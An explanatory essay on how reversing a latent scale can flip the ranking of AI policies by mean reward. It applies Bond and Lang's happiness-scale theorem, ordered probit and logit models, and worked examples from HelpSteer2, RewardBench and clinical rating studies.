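# Whether Reward Model Rankings Can Reverse When a Rating Scale Is Read Differently

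## Ratings, reward models and how policies are ranked

A reward model is an AI model that scores the quality of a response. Developers usually build one by asking people to rate or compare responses and training the model to predict their judgements. Ratings use a short ordered scale, such as one to five. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train and compare other AI systems. Researchers call such a system a policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. They usually judge a policy by its mean reward, the average score of its responses over a set of prompts.

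Economists who study happiness surveys have shown that the ranking of two groups by average happiness can reverse when the underlying happiness is measured on a different scale that fits the same answers equally well. Whether the ranking of two policies can reverse in the same way depends on what a rating does and does not determine about a response.

### From one rating to a ranking of policies

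*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public NVIDIA dataset in which about 1,000 annotators rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each attribute had a five-step scale coded from 0 to 4, so a response that a person would call "4 out of 5" for helpfulness is recorded as a 3. At least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined when the first three disagreed by more than two steps on helpfulness. Filtering removed about half of all annotations and left 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

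The reward model is a large language model with an extra layer that outputs five numbers, one per attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between each output and the rating, so the best prediction for a response is the average of the ratings it would receive. If two thirds of raters would give a response a 3 and one third a 4, the model should learn 3.33. The reward therefore depends on the numbers used to code the categories, here 0 to 4. If the dataset had coded its top category as 10 instead of 4, and raters had made the same judgements, the best prediction would have been 5.33.

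To train a policy, Wang and colleagues then added up three of the attributes using fixed weights (0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence). Distances between categories matter a second time in this sum, because the weights determine how many steps of correctness make up for the loss of one step of helpfulness.

What remains is the average. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) gives the formula for the one-step setting, in which a policy sees a context, acts once and gets its reward immediately. With prompts x, responses y, policy π and reward r, it reads:

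mean reward of π = average over prompts x of Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for all possible responses, each multiplied by the probability that the policy gives that response. Developers who rank policies this way put the policy with the higher expected reward first.

### Ordinal scales, latent quality and the reporting function

A scale is ordinal when its values have an order but the distances between them carry no information. It is an interval scale when equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Averaging requires an interval scale. For example, ratings of 2 and 4 have the same mean as two ratings of 3, but together they match the two 3s in quality only if the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

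The difference between ordinal and interval data is easy to overlook when ratings are coded as numbers. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which surveys practice in research on human-computer interaction, reports wide agreement that analysts should not treat a single rating question as a metric quantity. The dispute is over scales that combine several questions. A helpfulness rating is a single question, yet Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, find that leaderboards on which AI judges score AI systems routinely treat those scores as interval data. HelpSteer2 calls its ratings ordinal when it explains how agreement between annotators was measured, but its agreement statistic squares the distance between codes, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 weighs sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Its training loss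 also squares distances.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) describes two ways to learn from ratings: treating them as classes with boundaries, or fitting them as numbers by regression. It argues that using classes can waste information when people mean their ratings as quantities. This is a fair argument for the numerical reading, but it depends on raters meaning their ratings that way, which cannot be verified from the ratings alone.

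The standard approach treats distances between rating categories as distances in latent quality, a continuous, unobserved quantity that the rater sorts into categories using thresholds. A response whose latent quality lies between the third and fourth thresholds gets the fourth category, wherever in that interval it falls. Economists call this rule, including its thresholds, a reporting function. Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, traces the term in economics to a 2008 paper by Andrew Oswald and requires only that a person's report never fall when the latent quantity rises.

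Reporting functions can differ between people. In Goff's example, wealthier people might say more often that they are satisfied with life because they are happier, or merely because they say yes at a lower level of happiness. Similarly, a lenient rater of AI responses has lower thresholds than a strict one. Katoch and colleagues include a severity term for each judge in their model to account for this, and HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to each prompt one after the other, partly to calibrate their scores. Much of the work on happiness scales assumes that everybody has the same reporting function. But even if every rater used exactly the same thresholds, and so agreed perfectly, we would not know whether the fourth category covers a wide or narrow range of quality. High agreement between annotators (for helpfulness, HelpSteer2 reached 0.79 on a statistic whose maximum is 1)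 is evidence that they share a rule, but it reveals little about how far apart their thresholds are.

### Ordered probit and ordered logit

Two statistical models, the ordered probit and the ordered logit, turn this picture into probabilities. According to Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, the political scientists McKelvey and Zavoina developed the ordered probit in 1975 to study votes in Congress on the 1965 Medicare bill, and the statistician Peter McCullagh independently developed a related approach that led to the ordered logit.

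Suppose a response has a score s, and that its latent quality on a given occasion is s plus a random error. The rater chooses category k or a lower one exactly when this sum is at or below the threshold τₖ, which is to say when the error is at most τₖ − s. Hence:

P(rating ≤ k) = F(τₖ − s)

Here τₖ is the threshold between categories k and k + 1, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, so F(t) is the probability that the error is at most t. Five categories have four thresholds. The probability of category k is F(τₖ − s) − F(τₖ₋₁ − s), where the first term is 1 for the highest category and the second is 0 for the lowest. In the ordered probit, the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. In the ordered logit, it follows the logistic distribution, F(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), whose density has a similar bell shape but a standard deviation of about 1.8.

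In a logit model with thresholds at −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, a response with score 1 has probability F(−0.5), about 0.38, of being rated 3 or less, and probability F(1), about 0.73, of being rated 4 or less. It therefore gets a 4 about 35 per cent of the time and a 5 about 27 per cent.

The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, and the model estimates them along with the scores. It can therefore learn the missing distances from data, but only in units of the error. Multiplying the scores, the thresholds and the error by ten leaves every probability the same, as does adding 5 to all scores and thresholds. Statisticians therefore fix a zero and a unit by convention, which *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) describes as well known to be necessary for the ordered probit.

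The basic models also assume that the error has the same spread for every response. Economists often apply the formula to groups of people, where s is the group's mean and the error covers the differences among its members. Equal spread then means that happiness varies by the same amount in every group. A version with unequal spread replaces F(τₖ − s) with F((τₖ − s)/σ), where σ may differ between groups.

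The bell shape is also a convention, and it matters more than the choice of unit. If we replace latent quality and each threshold by their exponentials, every response stays between the same two thresholds and gets the same rating, but the normal distribution of quality becomes a skewed one with a long upper tail. More generally, Chen and colleagues state that any increasing transformation of the latent variable gives an observationally equivalent model if the thresholds are transformed the same way. We can test whether a normal error fits the data on the scale where the error adds to the score, but this doesn't show that we should take averages on that scale rather than on its exponential.

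Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the ordered logit to reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Their raters compare two responses on a graded scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", so the score in the formula is the difference between two rewards. They prove that if a reward model already puts every training example between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any constant above 1 lowers the training loss further, so no finite values minimize it. They address this by penalizing large thresholds. In such cases, the penalty the designers choose determines the unit of reward.

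### What it means for data to identify something

Econometricians call a quantity identified when every reading consistent with the data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value.

Suppose a spectator knows only that Ada finished a race first, Ben second and Cleo third. This order shows that Ada was faster than Cleo, but it does not determine the runners' average speed or whether Ben was faster than the average of Ada and Cleo. Speeds of 12, 11 and 6 kilometres an hour would produce this order, and so would 12, 7 and 6. The average of all three speeds is about 9.7 in the first case and 8.3 in the second. The average of Ada and Cleo is 9 in both cases, so Ben is above it at 11 and below it at 7. More races with the same finishing order would not settle either question. If the spectator assumes that the gaps in speed between neighbouring runners are equal, Ben comes out exactly level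 with the average of the other two, but that result comes entirely from the assumption.

More data reduce ordinary statistical uncertainty but do not resolve an identification problem. Katoch and colleagues similarly argue that when leaderboard judges are systematically biased, more comparisons only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong estimate.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) shows what ratings can determine about a reward function in robot control. People rate a simulated robot's behaviour, for instance as bad, neutral or good, and the method trains a reward function whose totals put the recorded behaviours in the same order as the ratings. Assuming noise-free ratings, the paper proves that the solutions of its training objective are exactly the reward functions that give every higher-rated behaviour a higher total than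 every lower-rated one. No objective can shrink this set without further assumptions. The method then trains a policy to maximise the expected total under whichever reward function training reached. In a one-step task, if a reward function belongs to the set, so does its exponential, or any other increasing transformation of it that the model can represent. The ratings provide no basis for choosing among these functions, but a policy's expected total can depend on which one is used.

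### Three orders that people call a ranking

"Ranking" can mean the order of several responses to one prompt, the order of reward models on a benchmark, or the order of policies by mean reward. Applying an increasing function to the scale affects these rankings differently.

An increasing change to the rewards preserves the order of responses to any one prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) uses this fact by replacing a response's reward with its rank among the responses a base policy would give to the same prompt, and proves that no strictly increasing change of the reward affects the result. This argument covers only changes to finished rewards. In models like HelpSteer2's, recoding the rating categories acts earlier, before training averages over raters, so it can reorder individual responses on which raters disagree. For example, a response that every rater gives a 3 beats one that half the raters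 give a 1 and half a 4, because the second averages only 2.5. If the top category is coded as 10 instead of 4, the second response averages 5.5 and ranks higher.

Reading the rating scale differently also leaves the order of reward models on a benchmark mostly unchanged, because accuracy on tasks that compare responses depends only on the order of a model's rewards. In RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues used, each of 2,985 tasks pairs a better response with a worse one, and a reward model scores a point when it gives the better one the higher reward. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly asks the model to put one right response above three wrong ones.

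The one exception in RewardBench 2 is Ties, a set of questions with several correct answers that makes up a sixth of the final score. Part of the Ties score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. If two correct answers score 5 and 4 and an incorrect one scores 2, the lower correct answer leads the incorrect one by 2, which exceeds the gap of 1 between the correct answers. If each reward r is replaced by 2ʳ, the scores become 32, 16 and 4. The lead is then 12 and the gap 16, so the same model fails this test.

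Accuracy ignores how far apart rewards are, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that two reward models would rank policies alike. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best model fitted to ratings scored 93.0 per cent on RewardBench, and the best fitted to pairwise choices scored 92.7 per cent. Their rewards could still be spaced quite differently.

A change of scale can reverse the ranking of policies by mean reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 1, 3 and 4. Policy A always gives the middle response. Policy B gives either the worst or the best, with equal probability.

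| | Reward r | Reward 2ʳ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst response | 1 | 2 |
| Middle response | 3 | 8 |
| Best response | 4 | 16 |
| Mean reward of policy A | 3 | 8 |
| Mean reward of policy B | 2.5 | 9 |

The policies swap places in the ranking even though the responses keep their order. Policy A corresponds to Ben, and policy B corresponds to Ada and Cleo together.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three operations. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second, potential shaping, adds terms that cancel along the way and leave only an amount fixed by the starting state. The third moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward.

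When a policy answers a prompt once and stops, a new reward preserves the ranking of all policies under the theorem only if it equals a positive constant times the old reward, plus an amount that may differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. The added amount doesn't affect the ranking because it shifts every policy's mean equally. If any prompt has three responses with different rewards, a scale that curves throughout, like 2ʳ, cannot take this form, so some pair of policies must change places. Because the theorem covers every possible policy, it does not show whether the two policies a developer wants to compare are such a pair.

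## How a change of latent scale reverses a comparison of averages

Happiness researchers compare two particular groups, such as married and single people. A theorem about all possible policies leaves open whether a change of latent scale can reverse a particular comparison like this. A latent scale is a way of assigning numbers to the unobserved quantity behind the ratings, and economists call it a cardinalization. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that, in the standard statistical models, some latent scale reverses the order of the two groups' averages unless happiness has exactly the same spread in both groups.

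The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang revised the article for several years, and some of its numbers changed. Their 2014 working paper of the same title has a proof that constructs the reversing scale. Their 2016 manuscript has a shorter proof and a rule of thumb for plausible scales. Their 2018 online appendix has the published article's empirical results.

For most of their argument, Bond and Lang assume that everyone has the same reporting function, though they think this unlikely. The trouble comes from differences in happiness within a category, which the surveys cannot measure, as Bond said in a 2019 Purdue University press release.

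### Why crossing distributions allow a reversal

One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, at every level, the share of it above that level is at least as large as the other's. A group that dominates another has at least as high a mean on every increasing scale. If neither group dominates, either one can have the higher mean, depending on which increasing scale we choose.

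Schroeder and Yitzhaki (2015), in *Revisiting the evidence for a cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, show why with a single formula. Write F_A(u) and F_B(u) for the shares of groups A and B at or below level u, and let h be the increasing function that turns the old scale into a new one. Then:

mean of B − mean of A (on the new scale) = ∫ h′(u) · [F_A(u) − F_B(u)] du

The bracket is B's lead at level u, meaning the share of B above u minus the share of A above u. The slope h′(u) is the weight the new scale gives that lead, and it can be large or small but never negative. If B leads at every level, the total is positive whatever the weights. If B leads at some levels and A at others, a scale that is steep where A leads and nearly flat elsewhere gives A the higher average.

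### The theorem and its proof

Bond and Lang's theorem covers unbounded distributions whose shape is fixed except for a centre m and a spread s, so that the share at or below u is F((u − m)/s). The normal and logistic distributions, which the ordered probit and ordered logit respectively assume, both have this form. If two groups have distributions with the same F on one latent scale, with centres m₁ and m₂ and different spreads s₁ and s₂, then their means come in the opposite order on some other latent scale.

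For the proof, we look for the level at which the two groups have equal shares below them. This happens where (u − m₁)/s₁ equals (u − m₂)/s₂, and solving for u gives:

u* = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

If the spreads differ, the denominator is not zero, so the two curves cross at a finite point, u*. The group with the larger spread has a larger share of its members below any level less than u*, and a larger share above any level greater than u*. Neither group dominates, so some increasing scale reverses the order of their means. If the spreads are equal and the centres differ, the curves never meet, and the group with the higher centre has the higher mean on every increasing scale.

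The 2014 proof also constructs a scale that reverses the comparison. It keeps the values on one side of a chosen point unchanged and stretches those on the other side, where the group with the lower mean is ahead, by a constant factor. If the factor is large enough, that group's mean becomes the higher one. The thresholds move with the scale, so nobody's answer changes.

The theorem assumes that both groups' distributions have the same shape on a single scale, which we cannot establish from the answers alone. We can always choose a scale on which one group is normally distributed, but the other group may not be normal on that scale. Bond and Lang point out that researchers who compare means with an ordered probit or logit already assume that some scale gives both groups the same shape. Their model is invalid if that assumption is false, and if it is true and the spreads differ, another scale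 reverses their result.

A researcher could avoid the reversal by choosing a different family of distributions. According to the 2014 paper, one group can dominate another in families with a third parameter even when the spreads differ, but researchers generally cannot estimate such models from a few rating categories without further restrictions.

### Why estimated spreads are almost never equal

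Researchers estimate the spreads by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. In large samples, these estimates vary around the true values in an approximately normal way. If the true spreads differ, the two estimates approach different values as the sample grows. Even if the true spreads are equal, the gap between the estimates varies around zero, and the chance that it falls within a tiny distance of zero is tiny. Small samples can produce exact ties because only a limited number of combinations of answer counts are possible, but ties become rarer as samples grow.

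Bond and Lang argue that a ranking is valid on every scale only if the true spreads are exactly equal, which a statistical test can fail to reject but never confirm. They accept that a difference between two estimates doesn't prove that the true spreads differ. But in the 2018 appendix, they tested equality wherever they had the underlying data and rejected it every time.

The objection does show that the mere existence of a reversing scale tells us little. When two distributions have nearly equal spreads but different means, the crossing point lies far out in one tail, where there are hardly any people. A scale that reverses the order of the means then has to give enormous weight to those few people. To judge whether a ranking is fragile in practice, we need to know how extreme the reversing scale must be.

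### Lognormal scales

Bond and Lang measure this with two families of scales. Let X be happiness on the scale where it is normally distributed, with mean m and standard deviation s, and let c > 0. The scale exp(cX) stretches the top and gives a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The scale −exp(−cX) stretches the bottom and gives a reflected lognormal, which has a long lower tail. Both increase with X, so both fit the answers exactly as well as the normal scale.

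The means follow from a short calculation. To average exp(tX) for any number t, we multiply exp(tx) by the normal density, which gives the exponent tx − (x − m)²/(2s²). Completing the square turns this into:

tm + t²s²/2 − (x − m − ts²)²/(2s²)

The last term belongs to a normal density with its centre moved to m + ts², and the area under any density is 1. What remains is exp(tm + t²s²/2). Putting t = c and then t = −c gives the two means:

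- mean of exp(cX) = exp(cm + c²s²/2)
- mean of −exp(−cX) = −exp(−cm + c²s²/2)

A larger spread raises the mean on the first scale and lowers it on the second. The centre enters multiplied by c but the squared spread enters multiplied by c², so for a large enough c the spread decides the order. If the leading group has the smaller spread, exp(cX) eventually reverses the ranking. If the leading group has the larger spread, −exp(−cX) does. The two means are level at:

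c = 2(m₁ − m₂) / (s₂² − s₁²)

If the answer is negative, the reversal occurs only on the scale with the long lower tail. Bond and Lang report their results with this sign.

Someone who insists that the normal scale is the true one can instead treat −exp(−cX) as a value judgement, under which a gain for an unhappy person counts for more than an equal gain for a happy one. The arithmetic is the same, but a ranking that reverses at a small c then depends on how much a society cares about its least happy members.

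### A worked example

The 2014 and 2016 versions both use an example with three categories. In group A, 20 per cent of people are in the bottom category, 60 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent at the top. In group B, the shares are 19, 53 and 28 per cent. B looks happier because it has fewer people at the bottom and more at the top.

We can set the two thresholds at 0 and 1, which only fixes the scale's zero and unit. In a normal distribution, 19 per cent of values lie more than 0.88 standard deviations below the mean, and 72 per cent lie below the point 0.58 standard deviations above it. Group B's thresholds are therefore 1.46 standard deviations apart, so its standard deviation is 0.68 and its mean is 0.60. The same steps give group A a standard deviation of 0.59 and a mean of 0.50.

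| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on the normal scale | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation on the normal scale | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Mean on the scale −exp(−X), where c = 1 | −0.72 | −0.69 |
| Mean on the scale −exp(−2X), where c = 2 | −0.75 | −0.77 |

B has both the higher mean and the larger spread, so the order reverses only on the scale that stretches the bottom. B stays ahead until c reaches about 1.75, and A leads at c = 2, where the thresholds are at −1 and −0.14. The top category then lies between −0.14 and 0, so having more people there raises B's average only slightly, while the bottom category extends below −1 without limit.

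The curves cross at −0.16, near the 13th percentile of both groups. The stretching method of the 2014 proof also works here but is much cruder, because by the formula above it has to stretch everything below the crossing point about eighteenfold before A's average becomes the higher one.

B leads at every level above the crossing point, which is below the lower threshold, inside the bottom category. The reversal therefore comes entirely from how unhappy the lowest 13 per cent of each group are, which the survey doesn't measure. The normal model implies a longer lower tail for B because B's answers are more spread out overall.

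Bond and Lang expected readers to call this trite, since one can always claim that the unhappy members of a group are far unhappier than their answers show. They reply that in this case the answers themselves are evidence of a larger spread in B. With somewhat fewer than 500 people in each group, a standard test would reject equal spreads at the 5 per cent level. This is a good reply if happiness is normally distributed in both groups on one scale. But three categories give only two free numbers per group, and the model uses both to estimate the mean and the spread, leaving nothing to check the shape.

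In another example from the 2014 paper, the order changes on the normal scale itself. From bottom to top, the shares are 55, 25 and 20 per cent for A and 55, 30 and 15 per cent for B. A's answers are at least as high as B's throughout, and an ordered probit with one common spread puts A ahead. If each group has its own spread, B is ahead, with a mean of −0.14 against −0.18 for A. A has more people at the top relative to the middle than B does, which implies a wider distribution. Because more than half of A is below 0, widening the distribution lowers its mean. According to the 2016 manuscript, normal and logistic models give such results when the median answer falls in an end category.

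### Reversals in happiness research

Bond and Lang then looked for the c that reverses prominent findings about happiness. Their values of c need careful interpretation because c is measured relative to the distance between the first two thresholds, which depends on the survey question. The skew depends on c multiplied by the standard deviation s. The mean of exp(cX) lies at X = m + cs²/2, which is cs/2 standard deviations above the centre. Average income in the United States is at the 74th percentile, which a lognormal scale matches when cs is about 1.29. Average wealth is at the 80th percentile, which corresponds to a cs of about 1.68.

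The 2016 manuscript treats values of c up to 2 as plausible, leaves somewhat higher values to the reader's judgment, and calls anything above 3 "quite implausible". In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey with three happiness categories, c = 2 puts the mean at the 73rd percentile. These cutoffs appear only in the manuscript. The 2018 appendix instead compares each reversal with the skew of American incomes and wealth, and calls these "reference points for the reader, not a guideline".

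The newer comparison is better because a fixed limit on c allows different amounts of bending in different surveys. In the British Household Panel Survey, which has seven categories of life satisfaction, the standard deviation is about 2.4 times the distance between the first two thresholds. In the General Social Survey, the ratio is about 0.6. A c of 0.5 in the British data therefore bends the scale about as much as a c of 2 in the American data.

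| Finding on the normal scale | c that reverses it, 2016 manuscript | c that reverses it, 2018 appendix | Skew needed in the 2018 appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| US happiness falls as national income rises | −0.70 | −0.68 | Well below incomes |
| Unemployment costs more happiness than inflation | 1.125 | 0.375 | Well below incomes |
| Moving out of a poor neighbourhood raises happiness | 1.33 | 1.33 | Below incomes |
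| Married people with children at home are less happy | −5.10, or −1.20 with controls | −0.74 for men, −0.64 for women | About the same as wealth |
| Married people are happier than the never-married | −12.82, or −9.33 with controls | 0.32 for men, −2.69 for women | Below incomes for men, far above wealth for women |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | −3.75 | −4.7 | Above wealth |

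The first row is the Easterlin paradox, economist Richard Easterlin's finding that richer times are not happier times. On the normal scale, average happiness in the United States from 1973 to 2006 was slightly lower when income per head was higher, and happiness was also less spread out. A scale that stretches the bottom therefore raises average happiness in the richer years relative to the poorer ones, and even mild stretching removes the paradox. The positive relation becomes statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only with more stretching, at c = −2.25, where happiness is slightly more skewed than incomes.

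The result matters for policy on unemployment and inflation. On the normal scale, one more percentage point of unemployment lowers a country's average happiness as much as 1.73 more points of inflation. Unemployment also widens the spread of happiness, so stretching the top of the scale makes it look less harmful. At c = 0.375, a point of unemployment lowers average happiness as much as a point of inflation. At c = 1.075, where happiness is as skewed as incomes, the estimated effect of unemployment on happiness turns positive, though it is not statistically significant. Stretching the bottom by the same amount makes the effect of a point of unemployment about 2.1 times that of a point of inflation.

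Country rankings move even more. The 2018 appendix ranks 59 countries using the World Values Survey. Nigeria is fifth on the normal scale, first at c = 1.72 and last at c = −1.72. The rank correlation between those two skewed scales is only 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some countries move much less. Uzbekistan stays between second and eighth place, and Iraq, last on the normal scale, stays in the bottom ten. In the 2016 manuscript, which used an earlier wave of the survey with 57 countries, Ghana fell from first place to 55th.

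The marriage finding's status changed the most between versions. In 2016 Bond and Lang called it their only fully robust result, since only an absurdly skewed scale could put people who had never married ahead. The 2018 appendix uses the British data and separates the sexes. Married men have a higher mean than single men but a smaller spread, and a mild stretch of the top of the scale (c = 0.32) puts single men ahead. For women the result held up, because reversing it requires a c of −2.69, which given the spread in the British data is about as extreme as the −12.82 in the earlier version.

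According to the 2018 appendix, only two findings require a lognormal scale more skewed than American wealth to reverse them: the one on marriage among women, and the one that disabled people are less happy than others. Reversing the decline in women's relative happiness takes an extreme scale, but a mild one (c = −0.35) is enough to make the decline statistically insignificant. Bond and Lang searched only lognormal scales, so a scale outside that family might reverse these findings with less skew.

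The choice of scale determines the answers to several questions at once, which limits how freely one can pick conclusions. In the 2016 results, for example, a scale that stretches the bottom enough to rank parents as happier on average than childless people, with controls for income and other characteristics, also removes the Easterlin paradox. At least with a lognormal scale shared by everyone, one cannot conclude both that parents are happier and that the paradox holds.

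Bond and Lang lean towards scales that stretch the bottom. They assume that unhappiness varies far more than happiness, which they call the "Tolstoy assumption", and defend this partly because it removes several puzzling results without creating implausible ones. It is reasonable to use outside knowledge this way, but a scale can't independently support the conclusions that were used to justify it. Other economists have since disputed which scales should be taken seriously.

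### Ranking groups without assuming a shape

Perhaps the answers could rank two groups without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The 2018 appendix gives the condition for three categories. The answers identify A as happier than B only if all of the following hold:

- nobody in A is in the bottom category;
- nobody in B is in the top category;
- A's share in the top category is at least as large as B's share in the middle.

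The first two requirements follow from the end categories being open. If even a few members of A are in the bottom category, they might be unhappy enough to pull A's average below B's. Likewise, a few members of B in the top category might be happy enough to raise B's average above A's.

The third requirement covers the worst case inside the middle category. Suppose A has 40 per cent in the middle and 60 per cent at the top, while B has 50 per cent at the bottom and 50 per cent in the middle. In the worst case, everyone from A in the middle category sits at its lower edge and everyone from B in that category sits at its upper edge. At any level between those edges, 40 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B are below, so A still dominates. If A instead had 55 per cent in the middle and 45 per cent at the top, 55 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B would be below that level, and the curves could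 cross.

Real surveys almost never meet this condition, because with enough respondents somebody chooses every answer. None of Bond and Lang's nine applications met it. The closest case was Malaysia, where none of the 1,300 respondents chose "not at all happy". Every other country had respondents in all four categories, so even Malaysia could not be ranked against any of them.

The 2016 manuscript discusses another way to recover the shape, which econometricians such as Arthur Lewbel developed for ordered categorical data. This method requires a measured variable that shifts happiness by a known amount and is unrelated to every unmeasured influence on happiness. As the variable changes, people cross the thresholds, and the rate at which they cross at each point reveals the distribution's shape.

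Bond and Lang doubt that any such variable exists for happiness. To reveal the whole distribution, its effect would have to outweigh the full range of everything unmeasured. Their example is marriage, which can range from newlywed bliss to fear of a violent spouse. It is also hard to think of an influence on happiness that has no connection with all the others. The data are unlikely to show whether the variable changes happiness or only how people report it. Their most basic objection is that "a known amount" presupposes a scale. If we assume that each extra unit of the variable adds the same amount of happiness, we have chosen the numbers the method was supposed to find.

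All these results assume that the groups share a reporting function, which Bond and Lang could test when there were more than three categories. Two thresholds fix the zero and the unit, and the remaining thresholds should be the same for both groups if they share a reporting function. Bond and Lang rejected this in every case they tested. In the British data, for instance, disabled people appear to need less life satisfaction to choose the highest category, with an estimated threshold of 6.74 compared with 7.73 for others. The test assumes that both groups are normally distributed on the same scale, so a rejection may mean that the thresholds differ or that this assumption is false. Either way, it undermines the usual comparison of means.

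### The parallel result for regressions

Many researchers run a regression, for example of life satisfaction on income, instead of comparing two groups. In *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017) show that another increasing scale may reverse the direction of an effect even when ordinary regression and ordered models agree on it. The two methods usually do agree, and this is a common defence of treating the ratings as numbers. Schröder and Yitzhaki found reversals in examples based on well-known empirical papers.

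Their condition resembles the crossing of two distributions. The working paper states it with a curve, but for one explanatory variable, such as income, we can check it by comparing averages. At each boundary between categories, we compare the average income of everyone above the boundary with that of the whole sample. If the average is higher above every boundary, income has a positive coefficient however we number the categories. If it is higher above some boundaries and lower above others, the sign depends on the numbering. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) points out that these conditions apply to regressions with a single explanatory variable, whereas most happiness regressions have many.

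Suppose a sample is split equally among three satisfaction categories, with average incomes of 30,000, 50,000 and 38,000 from bottom to top. The overall average is about 39,300. People above the first boundary earn more than that on average (44,000), but people above the second earn less (38,000). If we number the categories 1, 2 and 3, satisfaction rises with income. If we number the same answers 1, 2 and 10, it falls.

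## Applying the result to AI outputs rated by people

No published paper appears to apply Bond and Lang's theorem to reward models, or to ratings of AI outputs in general. The nearest work criticises single steps of the same reasoning. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that the steps of a rating scale are not amounts that developers can add up. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proves that average ratings can put two text-generating systems in the wrong order. *BeliefScope* (2026), which studies when language models change their answers, assigns 5,000 increasing sets of numbers to a five-category scale and finds that its main estimate never changes sign. This is a good test of the numbers given to categories, but it doesn't cover differences within a category.

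To apply the theorem to AI outputs, we replace groups of people with policies, respondents with prompt-response pairs, and happiness with response quality. A policy's responses to randomly drawn prompts then have a distribution of quality. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly describe AI systems as lotteries over texts. If two policies' distributions have the same shape but different spreads, some latent scale reverses the order of their means. Whether this matters for AI depends on whether quality lacks a unit, policies really differ in spread, a mean is the right summary, and raters share thresholds.

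### Quality has no known unit

If quality is the share of tests that a program passes, or the minutes an answer saves, it already has a unit, and a rating measures it only roughly. Overall helpfulness has no such unit because it combines accuracy, completeness, tone and more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* says that a usable unit would require a reward difference of 5 to be worth exactly five improvements of 1, but ratings from 1 to 5 don't guarantee this.

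There is also direct evidence that responses with the same rating can differ. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated two responses to a prompt and then said which they preferred. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. Happiness researchers can't run this check, because nobody can experience two people's lives and compare them. However, the preferences don't show how large the differences within a rating are.

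### Policies differ in spread as well as mean

In *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, six evaluators rated six AI models' answers to 50 questions about heart disease. The standard deviations of the ratings ranged from 0.76 for Grok to 0.99 for Claude. DeepSeek had a higher mean than Claude (3.79 against 3.72) and a smaller standard deviation (0.88). Yet evaluators picked Claude as the best model 22 times and DeepSeek 9 times, as we would expect if Claude's answers varied more.

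The standard deviation of the labels poorly estimates the spread of latent quality. When most answers get the top rating, the labels vary little even if the answers differ widely in quality. Fitting the normal model to the share of answers in each category gives a better estimate, but this is possible only for studies that publish those shares.

*Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* does so for explanations of electrocardiograms, which two clinicians sorted into three categories. The study did not fit a latent model, but the fit is exact with three categories. We set the thresholds at 0 and 1, as in the happiness example.

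| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Completely incorrect | 57.5% | 54.1% |
| Partially correct | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| Fully correct | 5.0% | 32.4% |
| Mean of the labels 1, 2 and 3 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| Fitted mean of latent quality | −0.13 | −0.29 |
| Fitted standard deviation | 0.69 | 2.83 |

Gemini has fewer explanations in the bottom category than GPT-4o and far more at the top, so it leads however we number the categories. But GPT-4o leads on the fitted normal scale. Because Gemini has few explanations in the middle, its fitted distribution is very wide, with more than half of it in the bottom category. The fit therefore implies that Gemini's worst explanations are far worse than GPT-4o's.

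This order is easily reversed. The scale exp(cX) puts Gemini ahead again once c exceeds about 0.04. At that point, Gemini's mean is only at the 52nd percentile of its distribution, compared with the 74th for American incomes.

Neither order shows which system gives better explanations. There were only 40 explanations from GPT-4o and 37 from Gemini, and the gap of 0.16 between the fitted means has a standard error of roughly 0.6. The difference in spread is clearer, at about three standard errors, but it assumes that both distributions are normal on the same scale. If all "completely incorrect" explanations are equally bad, Gemini ranks higher. That ranking doesn't follow if some of them would mislead a doctor into missing a heart attack while others would do no harm, and the three categories don't separate these cases.

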